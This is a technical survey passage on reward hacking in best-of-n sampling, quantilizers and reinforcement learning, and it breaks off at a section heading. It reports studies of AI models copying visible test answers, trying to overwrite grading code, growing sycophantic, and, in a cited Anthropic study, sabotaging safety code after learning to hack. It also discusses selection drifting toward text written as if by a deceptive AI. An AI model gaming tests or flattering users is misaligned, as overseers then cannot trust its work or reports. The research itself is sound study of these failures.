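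Text produced by always choosing the most likely token passes all four rules, since each rule keeps that token. Li and colleagues generated such text with the largest GPT-2 model in their contrastive decoding experiments. On Wikipedia prompts, its similarity to human writing was 0.05, compared with 0.87 for top-p sampling, and 71 percent of its four-token sequences were repeats. Repetitive text was also far too predictable to be typical, averaging 0.79 nats of surprisal per token, compared with 2.93 for text sampled from the model.

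Whether truncation stops a rare hack depends on how its low probability is divided among its tokens. Suppose the base model produces a hack once in a million answers. If the hack depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million, a floor of 0.0003 removes it. But the hack may depend on six tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 given the tokens before it. All four rules, at the settings in the first table, always keep a token with a probability of 0.1. If the hack has the highest score, a full search over the allowed tokens returns it every time.

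## What experiments show as the search widens

Researchers test how far a proxy score can be optimized by gradually widening a search and measuring true quality at each step. Quality usually rises and then falls with weak reward models, but with stronger ones it has sometimes kept rising through thousands of samples.

### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, using GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow written instructions. Human judgements of every output would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels.

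They found that simple formulas describe the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the base model's average gold score to zero. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if quality peaks at 20 draws, or about 2 nats, it returns to the base model's level at roughly 10,000 draws. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

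The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

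Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

They also tested the usual safeguard, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Its effect on quality was the same as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

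The gold model belongs to the same family as the proxies, so the curves don't show errors common to both. Gao and colleagues also did not measure how often the base model produced the outputs that lowered the gold score.

### What a falling curve says about rare hacks

The shape of a best-of-n curve gives some indication of how common bad outputs were in the base distribution. About 63 percent of the time, best-of-n returns an output from the top 1/n of that distribution, ranked by proxy score. If quality on a single prompt rises up to 8 draws but is much lower at 512, the outputs in the top 0.2 percent must be worse than many of those ranked just below them. A likelihood-ratio cap of 8 would keep these outputs rare, because it lets each become at most 8 times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

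Published curves average over many prompts, though, and an average can rise and then fall even when the hacks are common. Suppose that on 70 percent of prompts, half of the base model's answers are correct and the reward model scores those highest. On the other 30 percent of prompts, 80 percent of the answers are correct, but the rest make a mistake that the reward model scores higher.

| Draws (n) | Accuracy on the first 70% | Accuracy on the other 30% | Average accuracy |
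|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 4 | 94% | 41% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 3% | 71% |
| 64 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The average peaks at about four draws and then declines, as it would if the hack were rare. But on the prompts that cause the decline, the preferred mistake already made up one in five answers. Even when the search is limited to four draws, the system is wrong on more than half of those prompts.

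To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to count how often the base model produces the high-scoring bad outputs for each prompt. Researchers did not report these counts in the main experiments on learned reward models.

### Strong and weak reward models

Huang and colleagues replaced the gold model with questions that have checkable answers. They used grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For each question, they drew about 20,000 responses from each of several small language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four reward models supplied the proxy scores.

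The table gives their results for one base model, Mistral 7B. It compares best-of-n, which used 8,192 draws, with their chi-squared penalty, which uses at most that many. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, so a rise from 40 to 50 percent would appear as 25 percent.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, penalty | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
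| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

The reward model mattered far more than the search method. The tables cover 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model. Best-of-n with 8,192 draws did worse than the base model in nine of them, and all nine used OASST, the smallest reward model. With some of the other reward models, accuracy never fell as the number of draws grew.

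With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy showed the familiar rise and fall as n grew. The penalized method's accuracy rose and levelled off, and its proxy score stopped climbing too. But the penalty can reduce accuracy when the reward model is good, as it did for Mistral with ARMO-RM.

The comparison gives the penalized method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each combination but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws. Even so, it had the higher average in only 28 of the 44 combinations and the lower one in 15, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Best-of-n did about as well when n was well chosen, so the practical benefit of the penalized method is that a developer can draw more samples without knowing where accuracy peaks.

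They also tried 128 open-ended questions, with another language model as the judge. The results were too noisy to separate the two methods.

For one GSM8K question, the researchers plotted the scores of correct and incorrect responses separately. Under ARMO-RM, the best incorrect response scored lower than the best correct one, so a wide enough search always ends with a correct answer. They did not do this for the other questions, although 20,000 responses per question would have been enough to estimate how common high-scoring mistakes were.

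*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to work out when best-of-n keeps improving and when reward hacking sets in. It too found hacking on some datasets but not others. Where hacking occurred, its proposed method beat ordinary best-of-n with much less computation.

### Choosing where to stop

If quality peaks at some number of draws, developers can try to find that number and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure for this called HedgeTune. It ranks a sample of outputs by proxy score, obtains a true quality rating for each, and calculates the number of draws at which one more would neither raise nor lower quality.

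Let V(u) be the true quality of the output at position u in the ranking, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected quality of best-of-n is the average of V(u) × nuⁿ⁻¹. Its rate of change with n is the average of

V(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹

and HedgeTune looks for the n that makes this zero. The middle factor is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which is about 0.905 for ten draws. Going beyond ten draws therefore moves probability from outputs below that point to outputs above it, and helps only if the outputs above are better on a suitably weighted average.

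In the three-answer example, quality after n draws is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ. Its rate of change is zero at n = 4.4, which rounds to the earlier table's best choice of four draws. But this calculation uses the exact probability of the hack. A developer who rated 100 outputs would miss a hack with a base probability of 2 percent about 13 percent of the time, and would then see no reason to limit the number of draws. The procedure can also settle on the wrong point if quality switches between rising and falling more than once.

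Khalaf and colleagues tested tuning in an artificial setting where they knew how common the bad outputs were. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the proxy score agree with true quality except at the top of the ranking, where a higher score meant lower quality. In one version, the error affected the top 5 percent of outputs, and best-of-50 returns one of these 92 percent of the time.

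Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the candidate's score. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting achieved about 10 percent higher quality than best-of-n with the same number of draws. Best-of-n with fewer draws would have been a stronger baseline.

A second experiment used reward models with only 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model provided the true quality ratings. In some runs, the researchers simulated disagreement between human raters by corrupting 25 percent of the labels. Where true quality rose and then fell as selection increased, tuning the amount of selection recovered the peak. Where the small model's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, the best setting was to sample from the base model without selection. Limiting the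 search can't help in that case, because even mild selection favours worse outputs.

The same paper also proposes drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and adding one so there is always at least one. When scores are evenly spread, this comes within 0.007 nats of the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. Much as with best-of-n, the method can multiply an output's probability under the base model by at most the average number of draws. Quality again rose and then fell as the search widened.

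### More elaborate methods against tuned best-of-n

A new method can beat best-of-n at hundreds of draws simply because best-of-n performs better with fewer draws. A fairer test lets developers choose n using the same labelled data that the new method gets.

Yu and colleagues report enough results to approximate this comparison. Their method, "caution", penalizes responses whose reward-model features a small network fails to predict. They used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters as the base model and OASST as the reward model. The table gives first the best accuracy at any number of draws up to 512, then the accuracy at 512.

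| Task | Reward model only | Caution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined method at 512 draws beat the reward model at its best n by 1.8 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5 percent is relative and compares the combined method at its best with the reward model at its worst. On the two harder tasks, the combined method at 512 draws did worse than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

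Picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score did better than tuned best-of-n on all three tasks, though on MATH-500 the difference at 512 draws was within the margin of error. The result was clearest on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, where familiar responses were correct more often than high-scoring ones even though the base model was right at most 17.3 percent of the time.

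Yu and colleagues judged how familiar a response was by how well the small network predicted its features, not by how probable it was under the base model. They did not report how often the base model produced the responses that fooled the reward model.

One example is a word problem about three people's laundry. The response that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 was long and orderly, but it used the wrong person's laundry in one step and got 50 pounds instead of 100. It also didn't follow the required answer format. With caution, the response dropped to 996th. The network may have reacted mainly to the format, so some of the method's advantage could come from choosing properly formatted answers.

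The method works well only if the network is limited in size. Larger versions predicted the features better but gave lower accuracy at 512 draws, because they predicted the features of unusual responses too well. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, helped much less. At the same penalty strength, it gave 74.9 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 81.0 percent for caution.

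*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines scores from several models and uses labelled examples to set each score's weight. In its GSM8K experiment, one of four small language models wrote up to 200 candidates per question. All four then scored each candidate by its average log-probability per token. The researchers set the weights using 200 questions with known answers and tested on the other 1,119. The table averages accuracy over runs with 20 to 200 candidates.

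| Model writing the candidates | Single draw | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The weighted scores beat the strongest best-of-n baseline by 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models, but not for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-3.5-mini received the largest weight in all four cases. A single answer sampled from it was more accurate than any selection from the other models' answers, so a developer with access to all four would do better to use Phi-3.5-mini to generate the answers.

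Wang and colleagues also tested multiple-choice science questions with images, which the base model answered wrongly 36.6 percent of the time. They added an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. As they lowered its accuracy, the calibration reduced its weight, which became negative below about 40 percent accuracy. Wrong answers that the reward model favoured then became less likely. The calibration needed 200 labelled questions to achieve this, and a limit on plausibility could not have done it because every option was plausible.

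Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails, their method that adapts to each prompt, against best-of-n, soft best-of-n and linear weights. They used up to 1,024 draws, with three of the base models and all four reward models from Huang and colleagues' experiments. The accuracy of best-of-n and soft best-of-n often peaked and then fell. Linear weights levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than linear weights and did not drop later.

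Without the cutoff that Huang and colleagues use, these linear weights were a weaker baseline than the original method. In a separate test on general instructions, Hsu and colleagues estimated how many responses to each of 500 prompts scored near the top, but not how many of those responses were bad.

A search can also avoid extreme reward-model scores by producing fewer candidates. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the reward model's gradient, which indicates how to change a response to raise its score, and needs fewer than ten candidates. The method's accuracy rose steadily with more computation, while best-of-n's accuracy peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to less exposure to extreme scores, where the reward model is more often wrong.

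### Tests and filters that let bad outputs through

In programming, the proxy is often a set of automatic tests, and a system keeps writing programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when some incorrect programs pass. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks whose tests miss some of the ways a program can fail.

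Suppose that each attempt produces a correct program with probability p and an incorrect program that passes the tests with probability f. If every correct program passes, the first program to pass is correct with probability

p / (p + f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

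The total can still fall with more attempts, because the extra passes come mostly from hard tasks. For example, half the tasks might be easy, with p = 0.5, and half hard, with p = 0.001, while f = 0.01 for both. The system submits nothing if no program passes, and a wrong submission subtracts as much from the total as a correct one adds.

| Attempts allowed | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Correct minus wrong |
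|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| 6 | 49% | 4% | 45 points |
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 100 | 52% | 31% | 21 points |

After six attempts, the system has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and further attempts mostly add wrong programs for the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. Once they counted the harm from wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Weaker models had higher rates of false passes, so they could not match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong model, however many attempts they made. Some of the wrong programs that passed had other faults, such as poor coding style.

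On the hard tasks in the example, one attempt in 100 produces a wrong program that passes the tests, while only one in 1,000 produces a correct program. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the number of wrong submissions, but it can't change the ratio of ten wrong programs to each correct one. Only better tests or a better base model can improve that ratio.

Safety filters have a similar weakness when a system removes outputs that seem unsafe and then returns the highest-scoring one that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) finds that the selection step can amplify the filter's mistakes. If one in 1,000 accepted outputs is unsafe and the unsafe ones score highest, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 accepted outputs returns an unsafe one 9.5 percent of the time. A developer who tested the filter without the selection step would expect 0.1 percent.

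## When the hack is itself a plausible output

Caps and budgets limit harm only relative to the base model's behaviour, so they offer little protection if the base model often hacks. Suppose 5 percent of the base model's answers are hacks, and these outscore all the others.

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns a hack | Highest share of hacks under a likelihood-ratio cap of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
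| 4 | 19% | 20% |
| 16 | 56% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 100% |

If 5 percent of the base model's outputs are hacks, only a cap that lets no output become more than twice as probable as it was under the base model keeps hacks at or below 10 percent. A quantilizer that strict discards no more than the lower half of the base model's outputs. A KL budget of 3 nats lets a policy return a hack every time. Rejecting outputs below a minimum base-model probability doesn't help either. If the hack can be worded in as many ways as good answers can, each wording is about as probable as an ordinary good answer, so a threshold low enough to admit good answers also admits the hack.

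Common hacks are at least easy to find. If 5 percent of answers are hacks, 100 samples have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one, so developers who can recognize the hack will see it before they start optimizing. But an evaluator who likes an answer because it is long, agreeable or confident may not recognize it as a hack.

### Common hacks and their base rates

Length has no single base rate, because every model writes some answers longer than others. If a proxy simply preferred longer answers, best-of-64 would return an answer longer than about 98 percent of the base model's answers, on average. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), answers grew longer during reinforcement learning that started directly from a base model, even on questions the model already solved at the first attempt. The training weighted every token equally, which favoured long answers. Doubling the maximum length nearly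 doubled the average length but added little reward. When the training weighted each answer equally instead, lengths stayed flat.

Even a harmless habit can spread this way. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures.

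Researchers disagree about how common sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, is in base models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of that test on OpenAI's base models. According to *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, one model agreed with the user 56.7 percent of the time and another 52.6 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

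The disagreement probably arises partly because sycophancy covers several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open model families through training. All the base models often gave up correct answers for wrong ones and already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. But they agreed with users' opinions less than any later version did, and emotional validation and indirect answers became much more common when developers fine-tuned the models on example conversations. Some of the base models' responses were malformed, which makes their rates less certain. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B already has the internal components that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer, and that later training strengthens them.

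How often a base model produces a hack doesn't by itself determine whether optimization will make the hack more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-scoring outputs. As with best-of-n, sycophantic answers that score poorly become rarer, even if they were common at first.

There is less evidence on confident tone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* cites several studies in which later training left models more confident than accurate, and more confident than their base models. These studies suggest that later training adds much of the excess confidence, but they don't show how often base models sound more certain than they should.

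Programs that only appear to work are easier to count. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gave pretrained models tasks that could elicit reward hacking, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications, and tested whether a model would overwrite the function that graded its code. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counted programs that copied answers from the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

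| Hack | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking on tempting tasks | Claude Haiku, pretrained | 4.1% |
| Hacking on tempting tasks | Largest of a series of pretrained Anthropic models | 4.7% |
| Trying to overwrite the tests | Claude Haiku, trained further only on answer format | 0.02% |
| Copying from visible tests | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% |
| Copying from visible tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% |

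The last two rates are shares of the programs that passed the visible tests, and at least one of those two models had already been instruction-tuned. The criteria for the tempting tasks were loose, and an honest answer could meet some of them, such as "overly complex or pretentious language". Still, the subtle hacks were about 200 times as common as attempts to overwrite the tests.

If every task had a hack rate of 4.1 percent and hacks scored highest, best-of-64 would return a hack 93 percent of the time. The figure would be lower if hacks were concentrated on a few tasks, because the other tasks would have few hacks. With a 0.02 percent rate of attempts to overwrite the tests, best-of-64 would return such an attempt only 1.3 percent of the time.

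### From a base rate to a trained habit

Reinforcement learning can make hacking common in a model that initially hacks only a few percent of the time. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could edit both its solution and the test, then measured hacking on HumanEval, a different set of programming tasks. The two Qwen2.5 models in the table had first learned from example solutions, a few of which were hacks. After reinforcement learning on the puzzle, they copied from the visible tests in 38 and 41 percent of the programs that passed those tests.

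Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) isolated the effect of the starting rate. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. It counted the training steps until half the stories contained that word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
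| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarity delayed the hack but did not prevent it. The smallest starting rates are rough estimates, since they are based on only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. Rewarding a single word is also a much simpler flaw than those in a real proxy.

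With more realistic hacks, the starting rate is a poorer guide. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole. In some comparisons, the model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach a hacking rate of 50%. Training with more samples per problem could shorten this time, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack for training to reinforce. Putting easy problems first also tended to shorten it.

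One of their loopholes was especially close to ordinary behaviour. The prompt asked for minimal code that should pass the examples shown, and the reward also accepted any program that passed only those examples. Among the programs that passed only the examples, honest but faulty ones were fairly common and ones with hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet the hard-coded answers eventually dominated. One likely reason is that hard-coding works on almost any problem, so a model rewarded for it on one problem learns a trick that also earns reward on the next. Deng and colleagues found that reinforcing hard-coding on some problems raised the rate of hacking on others.

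Model families also differ. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models built on the same DeepSeek base. The one trained mainly on example answers hacked 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time, and the one trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base hacked 12 to 16 percent. Other parts of their training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

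A common hack can cause harm beyond the task. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic study of production training in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. An independent follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, also found some wider misbehaviour. If hacking code leads to sabotage elsewhere, an estimate of hidden harm that counts only the failed programs is too low.

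### Does staying within the base model's reach prevent hacking?

Research on reasoning seems more encouraging. If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model produces outputs that its base model could already produce, bizarre new hacks should be rare.

The best-known evidence for the first part of this argument comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared base models with versions trained on problems with checkable answers, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The trained models scored higher with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 samples.

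A base model also solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. For two competition problems, the base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as its own more typical responses. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, expanded the set of problems the model could solve. A light KL penalty did not preserve the base model's range. Single-sample accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower.

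Later work mostly supports this picture, with exceptions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably. Problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang counted a problem as unsolved after eight wrong answers, so the starting model might have solved some of these problems with more samples. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5 percent still counted as new after resampling or a closer reading.

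*Ring-Zero* found two phases in the training of a much larger model. Early on, pass@1024 rose as the model began to solve problems the base model had missed even with 1,024 samples. Pass@1024 then levelled off while single-sample accuracy kept improving. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can further extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well but may unlock new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its competence.

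Even if training never moved the boundary of plausible outputs, staying inside it would not prevent hacking. An output with a base probability of 1 percent has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. One with a probability of 0.1 percent has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 samples. Sampling at this scale would easily produce all the common hacks in the table of base rates. Even attempts to overwrite the tests, at 0.02 percent, would have about a 19 percent chance of appearing in 1,024 samples.

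Reweighting is also enough to make a common hack much more frequent. Raising its rate from 4 to 40 percent takes as little as 0.64 nats of KL divergence and makes each hack only ten times as likely. The evidence that reinforcement learning adds few new solutions is therefore of little use for predicting how often a trained model will hack, but it suggests that the hacks will be ones the base model already produces occasionally.

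In their first experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight ready-made models directly on the puzzle. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the actual task. This supports a limited version of the hopeful argument, in which a low starting rate of hacking can protect a model for the length of a training run, especially if honest solutions also earn the reward.

### More capable authors, less trustworthy authors

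In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn raises a different problem. A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution, and nobody knows how to write one down. The natural substitute is a language model trained on human writing. Developers could prompt it with a statement that it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by that person's description of how to do it.

With one draw, such a system is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for an extremely capable person produces better plans but increases the risk. The model might, for example, write as a biologist whose valuable invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

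Selecting the best of many draws goes further in the same direction. The winning text may read like the work of a better biologist than any now alive, or of the same biologist on their best day. It may also be what a deceptive AI would write while pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn argues that stronger selection changes which author the model simulates. The output becomes more powerful and more dangerous as selection moves it away from what ordinary good people write.

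A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that 98.9 percent of the base model's texts imitate ordinary authors, 1 percent trustworthy experts and 0.1 percent deceptive experts. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for ordinary authors, 2 for trustworthy experts and 3 for deceptive ones.

| Lowest score kept | Share of all texts kept | Ordinary | Trustworthy expert | Deceptive |
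|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 39% | 46% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 8% | 54% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1% | 37% | 62% |

The result depends on the assumption that deceptive authors score higher than trustworthy experts. If both groups averaged 2, there would always be ten trustworthy texts for each deceptive one, so the deceptive share would stay at about 9 percent. Jermyn doesn't show that deceptive authors would score higher, but this is plausible when the proxy measures how impressive a plan looks, since an author who doesn't have to be honest has more ways to impress.

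Jermyn also considers the method inefficient. Keeping the best thousandth of outputs takes about a thousand draws but provides only about ten bits of selection, equivalent to keeping the better half ten times in a row. Training a larger model for longer may be a more efficient way to gain the same capability.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on a generative model, when the training distribution is safe and mild selection is enough, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter thought the trade-off between selection and safety mattered less than the possibility that the training data was unsafe to begin with. Developers might address the cost by training a second model on the selected outputs.

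Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost has no upper bound. Jermyn agreed and doubted that any useful bound exists. But Taylor's theorem doesn't require an upper bound. It needs only a finite average cost under the base model, though this is hard to establish for a model that sometimes imitates deceptive authors.

A third commenter suggested selecting gradually. Developers would only ever ask the model for "pretty good" biology research, and would add its outputs to its training data so that the research it produces for that request slowly improves. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump to simulating a deceptive AI, but saw no reason a gradual path could not also lead from a median human to a dangerous model. The ratio caps also multiply across rounds, so ten rounds that each keep the better half can make an output 1,024 times as likely as it was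 in the original human data.

### Can developers choose a better base?

Better training data can lower the rate of hacks. Hu and colleagues took pretrained models and trained them further on invented documents that described Claude either as an assistant that never hacks its rewards or as one that often does. The documents contained no examples of hacking. The last column gives the chance that best-of-64 would return a hack if every task had the same hack rate and hacks scored highest.

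| Documents | Hacking rate, Haiku | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 93% |
| Claude never hacks | 2.9% | 85% |
| Claude often hacks | 7.2% | 99% |

Even the improved model would need a hack rate nearly 200 times lower to keep the risk with 64 draws at 1 percent.

Filtering worked much better in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. They collected about 15,600 solutions to the puzzle from a stronger model, of which 1.2 percent were hacks that had passed the test. Most of the models that had resisted hacking learned to hack when they were trained on this data and then with reinforcement learning, and one hacked 96 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data before training, that model's hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles correctly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

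The filter needed an exact check of whether each solution was correct. Choosing a better base is therefore partly circular, because developers must be able to recognize hacks to remove them from the base, and they could use the same ability to correct the proxy. But checking a fixed set of examples once can be feasible when checking every output during training is not.

A careful prompt is easier to use but less dependable. Jermyn notes that a request for a good person may produce someone who only believes they are good. Khalifa and colleagues found that instructions not to tamper with tests reduced hacking, but the stricter version also reduced correct solutions to zero. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" and told the model not to write about metals. The hack began to increase rapidly after 41 steps with that instruction, compared with 64 without it, perhaps because the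 instruction made related words more likely.

A safety-tuned model could also serve as the base. Hu and colleagues found that realistic further training reduced attempts to overwrite tests to zero or to a rate indistinguishable from zero. But such training often relies on people's preferences, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that tuned models agreed with users' opinions more than base models did. A developer who used a tuned model as the reference would start with fewer blatant hacks but more flattery, and the flaws of preferences as a proxy would become part of the standard for what is plausible.

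*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes keeping the policy as close as possible to the usual solution without letting sycophancy rise above the base model's rate. This prevents amplification if developers can measure sycophancy, but it still allows sycophancy at the base model's rate.

A low rate of hacking at the start doesn't ensure a low rate later, either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied two models trained to have a good character, one through assigned rules and the other through rules grounded in values. Both rarely hacked before reinforcement learning. The researchers then measured hacking on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions.

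| Reinforcement learning on | Assigned rules | Rules grounded in values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Tasks deliberately made hackable | 52% | 13% |

The model with assigned rules hacked less after ordinary training but far more after training that rewarded hacks. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour.

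## Long interactions and imitators that are unsure

Likelihood ratios multiply over repeated decisions. If a quantilizer keeps the better half of the options at each of 20 steps, it can make a whole sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it is under the base model. MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

If the steps don't affect each other and each does its own hidden harm, the quantilizer at most doubles the expected harm of each step, and so at most doubles the expected total. But some harms take many steps, such as a fraud spread over 20 transfers. Suppose the base model makes each transfer half the time if it has made the earlier ones. It then completes the fraud about once in a million attempts. If every transfer scores in the better half of the base model's options, the quantilizer completes the fraud every time.

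A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences and keeps the better half would complete it at most twice in a million. This quantilizer also gains less proxy score, but a smaller q can make up for that. In the table, the 20 step scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

| Selection | Expected total score | Ratio cap, whole sequence | KL (nats) |
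|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Better half at each step | 16.0 | 1,048,576 | 13.9 |
| Better half of whole sequences | 3.6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Best 1 in 2,100 whole sequences | 16.0 | 2,100 | 7.6 |

Selecting whole sequences reaches the same score with a cap 500 times lower, because it can choose a sequence that is good overall despite a few mediocre steps. But the system needs at least 2,100 complete sequences to choose from, and it has to predict how the world will respond to each action.

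### Limiting the time spent in each state

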